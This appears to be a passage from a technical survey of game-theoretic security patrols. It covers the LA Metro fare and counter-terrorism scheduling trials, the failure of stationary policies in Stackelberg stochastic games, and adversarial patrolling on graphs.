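Without delays, 11.2% of riders evaded the fare under the fixed schedules. The rise to 74.3% overstates the loss of revenue. Riders buy a ticket once their chance of being checked reaches 1.5%. Raising that chance further earns nothing, so the linear program's solution need not exceed it. This leaves many riders close to the threshold, where a small loss of coverage leads them to evade. But they still pay almost $1.50 on average in fines, so revenue falls much less than the evasion rate rises. At a 5% chance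 of delay, the abandoned schedules earned 73.5% as much as the MDP policy. Delle Fave and colleagues estimate that this gap would cost the Metro $2.4 million a year if 6% of its riders were potential evaders.

The fixed schedules were fairly weak baselines because neither included a sensible way to adjust after a delay. A dispatcher who recomputed the schedule from the officers' new position would have been a stronger baseline. The simulations also drew delays from the same MDP that the planner had used, so they measure the benefit of contingency plans only when the model is correct. The tests by Shieh and colleagues suggest that a wrong delay probability can substantially lower the defender's payoff.

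Making delays longer reduced revenue less than making them more frequent. With the chance of delay fixed at 10%, lengthening each delay from 5 to 25 minutes reduced the MDP policy's revenue by 3.6% and the randomly continued schedule's by 14.4%. Delays also had less effect when there were more units. As the chance of delay rose from 0 to 25%, the MDP policy lost 13.2% of its revenue with three units, 4.7% with six and 0.4% with nine. With many units, most riders already buy a ticket, so losing some coverage has little effect on revenue.

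Delays reduced revenue even less on the other three lines than on the Red line. The table gives revenue with six units and a 25% chance of delay, as a share of revenue without delays. Each solving time is the longest of ten runs with three units and a 10% chance of delay.

| Line | Stops | Trains a day | Rider types | Revenue kept | Solving time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 433 | 26,033 | 95.3% | 4.3 |
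| Blue | 22 | 287 | 46,630 | 97.2% | 14.0 |
| Gold | 19 | 280 | 41,910 | 99.1% | 24.3 |
| Green | 14 | 217 | 19,559 | 99.9% | 2.4 |

The program solved every problem in less than an hour, and it solved the versions with delays faster than those without.

### Choosing a policy when the delays are unknown

In the simulations, the planner was given the probability and length of a delay. Nobody had these figures for the real Blue line, where the sheriff's department had agreed to a trial. A continuous-time model could represent delays of any length, but Delle Fave and colleagues judged it too hard to implement and too slow to solve.

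They instead generated many possible MDPs at random. Each one allowed for delays of up to 30 minutes, and officers held up for longer would simply get a new schedule. The researchers divided the 30 minutes into five equal intervals, drew one delay length from each and gave each length a probability. They then chose a policy as follows:

1. Solve the patrolling game for each sampled MDP, which gives one policy per MDP.
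2. Estimate what each policy would earn in each of the other MDPs, using 100,000 simulated patrols.
3. Find each policy's lowest revenue across the MDPs.
4. Deploy the policy for which this lowest revenue is highest.

Suppose one policy earns $1.40 per rider in a first model and $1.10 in a second, while another earns $1.30 and $1.25. The rule selects the second policy, because its worst result is $1.25 rather than $1.10. (A different rule, minimax regret, would compare each result with the best one possible in the same model.)

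Delle Fave and colleagues call this cross-validation, but the delays are all invented, so the procedure holds back no real data. The guarantee covers only the sampled MDPs. The procedure also considers only policies that are optimal for one of these MDPs, although a compromise between several might have a better worst case. The rule can also be very cautious. If one MDP has such frequent delays that every policy does worst there, the rule selects the policy designed for that MDP, however unlikely that MDP is.

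The range of delays turned out to be wide enough. In the trial, the average delay was 12 minutes and the longest was 20.

### The trial on the Blue line

The trial took place on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day, a team of two officers patrolled the line for up to two hours, in the morning or the afternoon. They used game-theoretic schedules from the MDP policy on 11 days (855 minutes in total) and schedules from a uniformly random policy on the other 10 (765 minutes). Random allocation was the usual automated method at security agencies. The sheriff's department advised against testing fixed schedules again, because it could not accept failures in the field.

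The officers did not know which kind of schedule they had. One of them carried a smartphone with an app containing schedules the researchers had sampled from the policy in advance. After a delay, the officer entered the team's location, and the app found the closest state and displayed a new list of actions. If the delay happened on a train, the team had to get off at the next station first.

Delays were common enough to justify the contingency plans. On 18 of the 21 days, officers asked for a new schedule because of a delay. They made 16 such requests with the random schedules and 17 or 18 with the game-theoretic ones (the daily counts add up to 17, but the printed total is 18). That is about one delay every 50 minutes under either policy. Because both kinds of schedule could recover from a delay, the trial does not measure how much the contingency plans improved the results.

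If officers thought their current location was a poor place to check tickets, they could choose a better one and the app would give them a new schedule from there. They did this once on each of eight days with the random schedules, and never with the game-theoretic ones. Delle Fave and colleagues conclude that the control was in effect a random schedule improved by the officers' judgement. The changes probably helped the control, although moving to another station also takes time away from checking tickets.

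The game-theoretic schedules still did much better. Captures in the table include warnings, citations and arrests.

| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic | Uniformly random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| Captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Captures per passenger checked | 16.0% | 15.7% |

The differences in the first four rows were statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers tested this by dividing the patrols into segments of about 30 minutes and treating the segments as independent, because officers met different riders in each one. But segments from the same day share the same officers, weather and time of day, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent segments would. A test that compared whole days would have had only 21 data points. The days were also not perfectly matched,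 since two arrests ended one game-theoretic patrol after ten minutes.

The game-theoretic schedules produced more captures because they sent officers to places where they could check more people. The last row of the table, calculated from the paper's averages, shows that checked passengers were almost equally likely to lack a valid ticket under either policy. If the random schedules had reached 96.77 passengers at their own capture rate, they would have produced 15.2 captures, nearly the same as the game-theoretic schedules.

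This is a real benefit, and it comes from the model's use of passenger counts to decide where checks are worth most. But the random policy ignored those counts. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that a much simpler schedule that followed the crowds might have done as well or better. They had no time to test one, and they point out that riders would eventually learn to avoid officers who always went to the busiest stations. A schedule that chose stations at random in proportion to their passenger numbers would not have that weakness, and it would have been a better test of what the game theory added.

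The trial also did not test deterrence, which is the reason for modelling the riders' response. Riders could not learn much in 21 days about the habits of one team that patrolled for less than two hours a day. Delle Fave and colleagues therefore present the trial as a test of a maximin strategy, the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff. When the players' payoffs are opposites, this is also the best strategy to commit to. However, the guarantee is for revenue from tickets and fines, whereas the trial counted captures. Over a longer period the two could move in opposite directions, since a policy that persuades riders to buy tickets leaves fewer evaders to catch. Delle Fave and colleagues suggest a controlled experiment lasting about a year, but note that agencies tend to avoid long experiments because they interfere with daily security.

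### Patrols against terrorism and crime

The same group built the fare patrols into a larger system for the Metro called MOPSS (Multi-Operation Patrol Scheduling System). *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) argues that fare evaders, terrorists and street criminals behave too differently for one game to cover them all, so MOPSS has a separate game for each threat. The fare game is the one from the Blue line trial.

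In the terrorism game, the attacker studies the patrols and picks one level of one station to attack. The defender has several types of team, some of which work better together. Most teams have a 0.7 probability of preventing an attack when they patrol alone, but dog teams typically work only alongside other teams. The coverage of a target depends on the most effective single or joint activity there, so a second team adds coverage only if it is more effective than the first or if the two are more effective together.

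The researchers tested these schedules in an exercise with 80 security personnel, who formed 14 teams and patrolled ten stations. Planners from the sheriff's department wrote the schedule for the first three-hour session, and MOPSS produced the one for the second. Both schedules contained 24 individual activities and six joint ones. The planners needed a full day to write theirs. They let the teams decide which level of each station to patrol, so teams sometimes covered the same levels. MOPSS specified the levels and assigned the most effective teams to the most important stations.

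Security experts at each station, who did not know which schedule was in use, rated the patrols every half hour by scoring their agreement with 11 statements. MOPSS had the higher average on all 11, but the difference was statistically significant for only four, which were general statements about things like efficiency and the feeling of safety. The two-page version of *Security Games in the Field* instead reports 12 statements, with MOPSS scoring higher on all but the one about whether the schedule had stopped officers from taking or completing an action. The experts had found this hard to judge without seeing the schedules.

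The exercise compared one morning with one afternoon, and MOPSS was always used second, when the officers had already practised. It also measured impressions of security rather than success against an attacker. In his lecture slides *Game Theory and Security*, Tambe (2022) summarises it as the system outperforming expert humans, which is a generous reading, since four of 11 comparisons showed significant differences. He also lists the complexity of evaluating impact among the lessons of the group's deployments.

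The crime game drops the assumption that the attacker plans ahead. Criminals move along the line looking for opportunities, and change their beliefs about the patrols when they see officers. The attractiveness of station $i$ is

$$\text{Att}(i) = 1 - e^{-aN(i)},$$

where $N(i)$ is the number of past crimes there and $a$ is a positive weight. With $a = 0.1$, for example, ten past crimes give an attractiveness of 0.63 and twenty give 0.86, so each additional crime matters less. Criminals choose their next station by quantal response, based on its attractiveness and on how heavily they believe it is patrolled. The defender chooses the probabilities of moving between stations to minimise the total amount of crime.

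The resulting policy gave high coverage to two stations with many crimes and to four stations near them, where criminals might go to avoid the officers. Two teams of two officers followed it for two hours on each of two days, covering 14 stations between them. They wrote five citations, made two arrests and found the schedules easy to follow. The test had no control schedule, so it doesn't show whether the policy reduced crime.

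## Why the best policy may need memory, and why it is hard to compute

In the Metro fare and terrorism games, passengers and attackers make one decision and then wait for the outcome. In a general stochastic game, the attacker observes the state and acts at every step, so the attacker's response to the defender's commitment is a policy for the whole game.

If the defender's policy is stationary, finding the response is an ordinary planning problem. Let $\pi(s,d)$ be the probability that the defender takes action $d$ in state $s$. If the attacker takes action $a$ there, the next state is $s'$ with probability

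$$T^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \sum_d \pi(s,d)\,T(s,d,a,s'),$$

and the attacker's reward is an average of the same kind. Both depend only on the state and the attacker's own action, so the attacker faces an MDP and has a best response that is stationary and deterministic. Since the attacker needs no memory against such a defender, one might expect that the defender needs none either.

### A false theorem and its counterexample

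Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, published that expectation as a theorem stating that every discounted stochastic game has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in which both policies are stationary. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer then gave them a counterexample, and they labeled the theorem "FALSE" in their corrected version.

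The counterexample has three states. Play moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to state 3, where it stays, regardless of the players' actions. Only the attacker's action affects the payoffs in state 1, and only the defender's action affects them in state 2. The number $M$ is very large, $\varepsilon$ is very small, and both discount factors are close to 1.

| State | Action | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
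|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker plays L | $-M$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| 1 | Attacker plays R | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Defender plays U | 0 | $-M$ |
| 2 | Defender plays D | 0 | 0 |

Under a stationary policy, the defender's choice in state 2 cannot depend on what the attacker did in state 1. So however often the defender plays U, the attacker gains $\varepsilon$ by playing L, and the defender loses $M$. A defender with memory can commit to playing U after L and D after R. With discount factor $\gamma$, the attacker then gets $\varepsilon - \gamma M$ from L and 0 from R, so the attacker plays R and the defender loses nothing. Since $M$ can be arbitrarily large, the best stationary policy can be worse than the best policy by any amount.

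Vorobeychik and Singh identify two mistakes in their proof. They assumed that a single policy is best for the defender from every state, and they worked backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. Backward reasoning misses the threat in the counterexample because, once play reaches state 2, the defender has no reason to prefer U to D. U is useful only for its effect on a choice the attacker has already made.

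A modeller could instead split state 2 into two states, one for each action the attacker might have taken. The defender can then make the same threat with a stationary policy in the larger game. Whether a policy needs memory depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. But a state that records the whole history brings back the exponential growth that stochastic games are meant to avoid.

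In *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) turned the counterexample into a test problem with a penalty of 1,000 and a possible return to the start. Over three steps, their planner's policy gave the defender a payoff of 0 with memory and −1,000 without it. Over six steps, the payoffs were 0 and −2,000. Memory made no difference to the defender's payoff in their other four test problems.

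### When a stationary policy is enough

The defender does not need memory when the players' payoffs are exact opposites and they share a discount factor. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) restates Shapley's result that each player in such a game has an optimal stationary strategy. The attacker's optimal strategy guarantees the attacker a payoff of at least $v$ against every defender policy, including policies with memory, and the defender's optimal stationary strategy already holds the attacker to $v$.

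The other exception that Vorobeychik and Singh prove is a team game, in which both players have the same payoffs and the same discount factor. A planner can treat the pair as one decision-maker who chooses both actions, which gives an ordinary MDP with a deterministic stationary solution. Neither player can gain by departing from that solution, because it already maximizes the payoff they share.

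Many patrolling models fall under the first exception because they assume opposite payoffs, but this assumption is easy to break. In one version of Vorobeychik and Singh's harbour patrol, the players agree on the value of every site, but only the attacker is averse to risk. Their payoffs are therefore not opposites, and the guarantee does not apply.

### Players who discount the future differently

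Opposite payoffs are not enough if one player is more patient than the other. The lecture slides of Vorobeychik, An and colleagues (2012), *Stochastic Stackelberg Games, with Applications to Adversarial Patrolling*, sketch why an impatient defender may need memory against a patient attacker: the defender can make waiting attractive. (The summary slide nevertheless repeats the false theorem.)

Suppose a guard leaves the same base every morning and can protect one of two equally valuable targets. The attacker can strike once, on any day, and gains 1 at an unguarded target. Under a stationary policy, the guard follows the same probabilities every day, so the attacker strikes on the first day and succeeds at least half the time. The defender could instead send the guard to each target with equal probability for three days and keep the guard at base from the fourth. With a discount factor of 0.99,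 the attacker values a certain success on the fourth day at 0.97, so it waits. With a discount factor of 0.1, the defender values that loss at 0.001.

*Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which the player who commits is the more patient one. In its main example, the defender's discount factor is 0.9 and the attacker's is 2/3. Every payment goes from one player to the other. A coin toss decides who moves next. The attacker can either end the game or take 1 from the defender and hand over the move. Whether the defender gets the move from the coin toss or from the attacker, it can either end the game or make the attacker pay it 1 at every later step.

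The payments begin two steps after the attacker takes the 1. When taking it, the attacker values the payments at $(2/3)^2/(1-2/3) = 4/3$, while the defender values them at $0.9^2/(1-0.9) = 8.1$. The attacker is therefore willing to take the 1 if the defender will demand the payments with probability at most 3/4. If the coin toss leads straight to the defender's move, the attacker has no decision to make, so the defender should always demand the payments.

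| Defender's policy | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always demand the payments | 4.05 |
| Demand them with probability 3/4 by either route | 5.32 |
| Always demand them after the direct route, and with probability 3/4 after the attacker's move | 6.33 |

The best policy needs memory, because the defender should act differently in the same state depending on how the game reached it. It also needs randomisation, even though the players never move at the same time. If the players had equal discount factors, neither memory nor randomisation would be necessary in a game like this one.

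Bahmani and colleagues define the attacker's choice in two ways. They introduce it as a contract in which the defender proposes policies for both players, and the attacker either rejects the proposal before the first move or commits to following it to the end. The attacker accepts unless it would do better in the ordinary zero-sum game played with its own discount factor. But for games in which the defender cannot pay the attacker to accept, their formal definition is the usual one, in which the attacker's policy must be a best response to the defender's.

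The figure of 6.33 depends on the usual definition. Under the contract rule, the defender could earn 6.57 by demanding the payments with probability 5/6 after the direct route and with certainty after the attacker's move. The attacker's average loss over the whole game would still be 2/3, the same as after rejecting the contract. But an attacker who was free to reconsider would end the game instead of taking the 1. Since a defender can seldom hold an attacker to a contract, the usual definition suits security games better.

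Paying the attacker makes planning much easier under the contract rule. Bahmani and colleagues show that if the discount factors are not too close together, finding the best contract is no harder than solving an ordinary discounted game with opposite payoffs. One payment at the start is enough, and the policies need to depend on the step number only for a limited initial period. They also prove that without payments, finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard, as is finding the best policy that depends on both the state and the step number.

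### Computing the best stationary policy

A general policy with memory may be impossible to write down in an endless game. Vorobeychik and Singh therefore look for the best stationary policy, even though it may not be the best policy overall. If the attacker takes action $a$ in state $s$, the total payoff to player $i$ (defender $D$ or attacker $A$) is

$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_d \pi(s,d)\Bigl[R_i(s,d,a) + \gamma_i \sum_{s'} T(s,d,a,s')\,V_i(s')\Bigr],$$

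where $V_i(s')$ is the player's payoff from state $s'$ onwards. Let $y(s,a)$ equal 1 if the attacker chooses $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, with exactly one choice per state. If play starts in state $s$ with probability $\alpha(s)$, the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi,y,V}\;& \sum_s \alpha(s)\,V_D(s)\\
\text{subject to}\;\;& 0 \le V_A(s) - Q_A(s,a) \le Z\,\bigl(1-y(s,a)\bigr) &&\text{for all } s,a,\\
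& V_D(s) - Q_D(s,a) \le Z\,\bigl(1-y(s,a)\bigr) &&\text{for all } s,a,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $Z$ is a large constant and the probabilities $\pi(s,d)$ add up to 1 in each state. The first constraint forces the attacker to choose a best response, using the same device as the Metro program for several types of attacker. The second credits the defender with no more than that response yields.

The difficulty is that $Q_i$ multiplies the unknown probabilities $\pi$ by the unknown values $V_i$. Vorobeychik and Singh remove these products by restricting each probability to a short list of levels, such as 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. A variable $b$ equals 1 if the policy uses a given level and 0 otherwise. Linear constraints can replace the product $w = bV$:

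$$-Zb \le w \le Zb, \qquad V - Z(1-b) \le w \le V + Z(1-b).$$

These constraints force $w$ to equal $V$ when $b$ is 1 and 0 when $b$ is 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which much better solvers exist.

Vorobeychik and Singh compared the two programs on 100 small random games, using five probability levels for the approximate one. With six states, the exact program took 1,964 seconds on average and the approximate one took 25. The approximate program also found better policies, with an average payoff of 11.26 compared with 9.64, because the solver for the exact program can stop at a solution that is not the best one. That solver found no valid solution in a fifth of the games.

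They also give a bound on the loss from using a list of levels, but the proof has a gap because it assumes that any policy can be rounded to a nearby one on the list without changing the attacker's response. Suppose the attacker plays R only if the defender plays U with probability at most 0.3. The defender earns 1 from U against R and 0 otherwise, so the best commitment earns 0.3. With the levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the defender earns nothing, although the bound on the loss is only 1/6. A finer list solves the problem in this example, but it may not if the response the defender wants is optimal only at one exact probability that the list never includes.

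### Why value iteration can fail

Value iteration, a simpler method for ordinary MDPs, starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly recomputes each value from the values of the possible next states until the values settle. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to games with commitment. In each state, the method adds the discounted values of the next states to the immediate rewards, solves the resulting one-shot Stackelberg game, and records both players' payoffs as the new values.

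They prove that this finds the best stationary policy from every starting state if the attacker cares only about immediate rewards, or if the defender alone controls the transitions. In both cases, the attacker's choice in a state does not depend on the attacker's future payoffs. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that value iteration also converges when the two players' payoffs are opposites.

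Memory can still help where these results apply. Conitzer's counterexample meets Bucarey and colleagues' second condition because neither player affects the transitions. Value iteration therefore converges to the best stationary policy, which loses $M$.

Outside these cases, value iteration can converge to the wrong policy. Bucarey and colleagues give an example that can be read as a loitering problem. The attacker starts in a state with the payoffs below, where the defender's payoff is listed first.

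| | Attacker stays | Attacker leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender is strict** | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **Defender is lenient** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Play remains in this state only if the attacker stays while the defender is lenient. Otherwise, it moves permanently to a second state, where the defender can earn 2 per step and the attacker 0. The defender's discount factor is 1/4 and the attacker's is 1/2.

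A defender who is always lenient gets 0, because the attacker stays forever and collects 1 per step, for a total of 2. If the defender is strict a third of the time, the attacker averages 0 per step and no longer gains by staying. Ties are broken in the defender's favour, so the attacker leaves. The defender averages 0 on that step and then earns 2 per step, for a total of 2/3.

Value iteration does not find this policy because it chooses the defender's probabilities for one step while holding the attacker's future payoff from staying fixed at 2. A stationary commitment to be strict a third of the time would also lower that payoff on every future visit. With the future payoff held fixed, the defender would have to be strict all the time to remove the attacker's reason to stay, for a total payoff of −1/3. The method therefore settles on leniency, with a payoff of 0.

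When the defender's discount factor is above 1/3, the values cycle without settling. When it is below 1/5, no stationary policy is best from both states. A defender who starts in the first state does best by promising the attacker a reward in the second, but one who starts in the second has no reason to offer it. Vorobeychik and Singh's program avoids this conflict by weighting the starting states, and in Bucarey and colleagues' tests it favoured the state with more weight.

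*Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2024) attributes the general problem to the attacker's assumed response, which may not be a best response to the defender's whole policy. It finds the same flaw in an earlier definition of optimal values that solves a Stackelberg game in each state. Some forms of Q-learning also solve a game in each state.

The error can be large in patrolling problems. Bucarey and colleagues simulated a guard and a mobile attacker on maps with ten locations. They compared value iteration with a policy that treats every step as a one-shot game. The table gives the defender's average payoff over all starting states when the defender's discount factor is 0.9.

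| Map | Attacker ignores the future: value iteration | Attacker ignores the future: simple policy | Attacker's discount factor is 0.9: value iteration | Attacker's discount factor is 0.9: simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 9.96 | 8.38 | −17.67 | 6.77 |
| Path | 9.07 | 6.69 | −14.10 | 4.94 |
| T-shape | 10.62 | 8.13 | −12.96 | 6.14 |

Value iteration converged in all of these tests, so convergence alone is not evidence that a policy is good. On a fourth map, where every location linked directly to every other, the two policies did about equally well.

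Dibangoye and colleagues make step-by-step planning work by tracking more than the current state. After each step of the defender's plan, their method lists the situations that every possible attacker behaviour could have produced, along with both players' payoffs so far. It identifies the attacker's best response only when the plan is complete. Each list serves as one state of a larger MDP, which they prove has the same solutions as the original game. The lists grow quickly, so in practice the method works with a sample of them. A six-step patrolling problem took 66 seconds to solve with memory and 4 seconds without. The defender's payoff was the same in both cases because the players' payoffs were opposites.

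### How hard the general problem is

Letchford and colleagues classify the problem by how much the defender can remember and whether it can send the attacker signals about its future actions.

| | No memory | Fixed number of past steps | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without signals** | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| **With signals** | NP-hard | NP-hard | Efficient approximation |

The proof for a defender without memory uses 3SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". In the game, a clause is drawn at random and the defender selects one of its three terms. The attacker then either cooperates, which gives the defender 1, or refuses. Each variable also has a state in which the defender chooses "true", which gives the attacker 1, or "false", which gives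 the attacker nothing. These payoffs already allow for discounting.

- If the term is $x$, refusing pays the attacker 1 at once, while cooperating leads to the state for $x$. The attacker cooperates only if the defender has committed to "true" there.
- If the term is "not $x$", cooperating pays the attacker nothing, while refusing leads to the state for $x$. The attacker cooperates only if the defender has committed to "false".

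The defender therefore earns 1 from a clause exactly when at least one of its terms is true. A defender who cannot remember the clause has to give each variable the same value every time. An average payoff of 1 is possible only if a single set of values satisfies every clause, so finding the best policy would also solve 3SAT.

A defender who remembers $h$ steps gains nothing from that memory if the game has $h$ empty steps before each variable's state, because the defender has forgotten the clause by the time the game reaches that state. The construction fails if the defender has unlimited memory, because the defender can then set a variable to true for one clause and false for another.

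For unlimited memory without signals, Letchford and colleagues use the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each item corresponds to a threat the defender can make. With each threat, the defender gains the item's value and the attacker loses the item's weight. At the start, the attacker can leave the game, losing an amount equal to the weight limit. If the attacker would lose more than that from the threats combined, the attacker leaves and the defender gets nothing. The defender therefore has to find the most valuable set of threats that the attacker will tolerate.

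### Why signals help

In a one-shot game with a single attacker, signals don't help the defender. Each signal would lead the attacker to expect a certain mixture of actions, and the defender could do just as well by committing to the best of those mixtures. Over several steps, signals can help because the attacker makes some decisions before receiving them.

Letchford and colleagues give an example in which the attacker first chooses whether to leave with a payoff of 1 or continue. If the attacker continues, both players act at the same time.

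| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, $\varepsilon$ | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

The defender gets a positive payoff only if the attacker plays L, and the attacker plays L only if the defender is almost certain to play U. But the attacker then expects only about $\varepsilon$ from continuing, so it leaves, and the defender gets 0 without signals. If the defender can send signals, it can promise to toss a coin between U and D and announce the result once the attacker has continued. The attacker plays L after U and R after D, and gets $1+\varepsilon/2$ on average, more than it would get by leaving. The defender gets 1 on average.

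The signal has to come at the right time. In another of their examples, the attacker can leave at the start with a payoff of 2 or continue to a second decision. Stopping there gives the defender 2 and the attacker 1. If the attacker instead goes on to a last state, the attacker gets 3 if the defender plays U and 0 if the defender plays D. The defender tosses a coin between U and D and announces the result just before the second decision. The attacker goes on after U and stops after D, which averages 2, the same as leaving at the start, and the defender averages 1.

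If the defender announced the result before the first decision, the attacker would leave whenever it was D. If the defender announced it after the second decision, the attacker would always go on at that decision, for an average of 1.5, rather than stop for 1. Since the attacker could get 2 by leaving at the start, it would do that instead, and the defender would get nothing in either case.

Letchford and colleagues' approximation for unlimited memory with signals adapts an existing algorithm, QPACE. For every state, it keeps the set of payoff pairs that the two players could achieve from there, and repeatedly removes those that would require the attacker to act against its own interest. In random games, its running time grew in proportion to the number of states. Commitment also mattered less in these games when the players were patient. A patient player can deter the other with threats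 that would be worth carrying out anyway, so the extra threats that commitment makes credible add little.

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, give an exact algorithm for fixed-length games in which only one player moves at a time. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the game, whereas earlier exact algorithms worked on the full tree of moves, which can be far larger. The defender draws a complete plan at random and reveals each recommended action only when play reaches the state where it applies. If the defender recommended the attacker's whole plan at the start, the problem would be NP-hard again.

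The algorithm relies on the defender being able to threaten the worst possible punishment for ignoring a recommendation. The threat doesn't reduce the defender's payoff, because an attacker who responds optimally never triggers it. The worst punishment is also easy to find, since after a deviation the defender's only aim is to minimise the attacker's payoff.

The remaining step is to find the best plan that the attacker has no reason to abandon. For each state and action, the algorithm considers the highest payoff the defender can get for each payoff promised to the attacker. These pairs form a curve, which the algorithm can build from the curves of later states. A complete curve can have exponentially many corners, so the algorithm computes only the points it needs.

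The requirement that players take turns excludes many patrolling games. In Vorobeychik and colleagues' harbour model, for example, the attacker strikes at the same moment as the boat moves, without knowing where it will go. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm requires each player to see the other's move before responding, which would let the attacker strike wherever the boat had not gone.

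## Patrolling a graph while the attacker watches

An adversarial patrolling game is a stochastic game played on a graph, a set of places connected by edges. The guard moves along one edge at each step. The attacker knows the guard's policy and sees where the guard is, but doesn't know which move the guard will draw next. At each step, the attacker either waits or strikes one target, and can strike only once.

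Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012), in *Adversarial Patrolling Games*, write the problem as a mathematical program for players with opposite payoffs. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the probability that a guard at place $i$ moves to place $j$ next. Let $U^u(j)$ and $U^c(j)$ be the attacker's payoffs for striking $j$ when it is uncovered and covered, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If $v_i$ is the attacker's payoff when the guard is at $i$, the defender solves

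$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\pi,v}\; \sum_i v_i \quad \text{subject to}\quad & v_i \ge (1-\pi_{ij})\,U^u(j) + \pi_{ij}\,U^c(j) &&\text{for all } i,j,\\
& v_i \ge \gamma \sum_j \pi_{ij}\,v_j &&\text{for all } i,
\end{aligned}
$$

where the probabilities at each place add up to 1 and $\pi_{ij}$ is 0 if no edge leads from $i$ to $j$. The first constraint covers an immediate strike and the second covers waiting. Minimising the sum pushes each $v_i$ down to whichever of the two pays the attacker more. If an attack takes one step, this is an ordinary discounted game with opposite payoffs, so a stationary policy is enough.

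### Three targets in a line

Suppose targets A, B and C lie in a line. The guard starts at B and can stay put or move to a neighbouring target. An attack on any target takes one step and is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Leaving B is risky. A guard at A cannot reach C in one step, so the attacker strikes C and succeeds for certain. The same holds with A and C reversed, so $v_A = v_C = 1$. At B, the guard should treat the two ends alike, because the attacker would strike the one that the guard visits less often. If the guard moves to each end with probability $a$, then

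$$v_B = \max\bigl\{\,1-a,\;\; 2a,\;\; \gamma\,[\,2a + (1-2a)\,v_B\,]\,\bigr\}.$$

The three terms are the attacker's payoffs for striking an end, striking B and waiting.

If the attacker is impatient, only the first two terms matter. They are equal at $a = 1/3$, which gives the attacker 2/3. Waiting one step would then give the attacker $\gamma\,(2/3 + 1/3 \times 2/3) = 8\gamma/9$, which is no better than 2/3 when $\gamma$ is at most 0.75.

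A more patient attacker would exploit this policy. At $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting for the guard to leave B and then striking the far end pays 0.86. The guard therefore has to leave B less often, even though this exposes the ends to an immediate strike. The best $a$ makes the attacker indifferent between striking an end and waiting:

$$1-a = \gamma\,[\,2a + (1-2a)(1-a)\,], \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad 2\gamma a^2 = (1-\gamma)(1-a).$$

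At $\gamma = 0.9$, the solution is $a \approx 0.21$, and the attacker gets about 0.79.

| Attacker's discount factor | Probability of moving to each end | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 1 | any | 1 |

An attacker who had to choose a time and place in advance would get only 2/3, because the guard could cover each target with probability 1/3 at every step. Watching the guard therefore gains the attacker about 0.12 at a discount factor of 0.9.

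In the last row of the table, the attacker has unlimited patience and eventually succeeds whatever the guard does, so every policy looks equally good. Vorobeychik and colleagues show the same effect on a map of New York harbour. A planner who assumes unlimited patience has no reason to move the boat from its base, and leaving it there gives the attacker a payoff of 1. If the attacker's discount factor is really 0.5, a better patrol would have cut that payoff to 1/2.

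### Attacks that take several steps

Picking a lock or cutting a fence takes time, and a guard who arrives before the attacker has finished can still stop the attack. If an attack takes $h$ steps, the planner needs the probability that the guard reaches the target within $h$ steps. Let $f^t_{ij}$ be the probability that a guard at $i$ reaches $j$ for the first time after exactly $t$ steps. Then

$$f^1_{ij} = \pi_{ij}, \qquad f^t_{ij} = \sum_{k \ne j} \pi_{ik}\, f^{t-1}_{kj},$$

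and the attack succeeds with probability $1 - \sum_{t=1}^{h} f^t_{ij}$. The condition $k \ne j$ prevents double counting. The program for longer attacks in *Adversarial Patrolling Games* omits it, so a guard who stayed at a target for three steps would count as catching the attacker with "probability" 3. The later paper by Vorobeychik and colleagues counts only first arrivals.

Longer attacks change what the guard needs to remember. Suppose that attacks on the line of three targets take four steps. A guard who walks back and forth between A and C visits each end every four steps and B every two, so every attack fails, no matter when it starts. To follow this route, the guard has to remember at B which end it came from. A stationary policy can't use that memory, and the best one chooses each end with probability 1/2. If an attack on C starts as the guard leaves A, it succeeds when the guard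 returns to A twice in a row, which happens a quarter of the time.

One remedy is to include the guard's last $K$ positions in the state, but this makes the problem grow quickly. On a map with ten targets and an edge between every pair, a guard who can also stay put has 1,000 possible histories of length three. With three guards at different targets, there are 120 possible placements at each step and more than 1.7 million histories of that length. Vorobeychik and colleagues measured the effect on random maps with ten targets and attacks that take three steps.

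| Positions remembered | Attacker's average payoff | Average solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1,325 |

Remembering a second position was clearly worthwhile here, but remembering a third added little and took more than 20 minutes. The line of three targets shows that memory can matter far more on some maps than it does on average.

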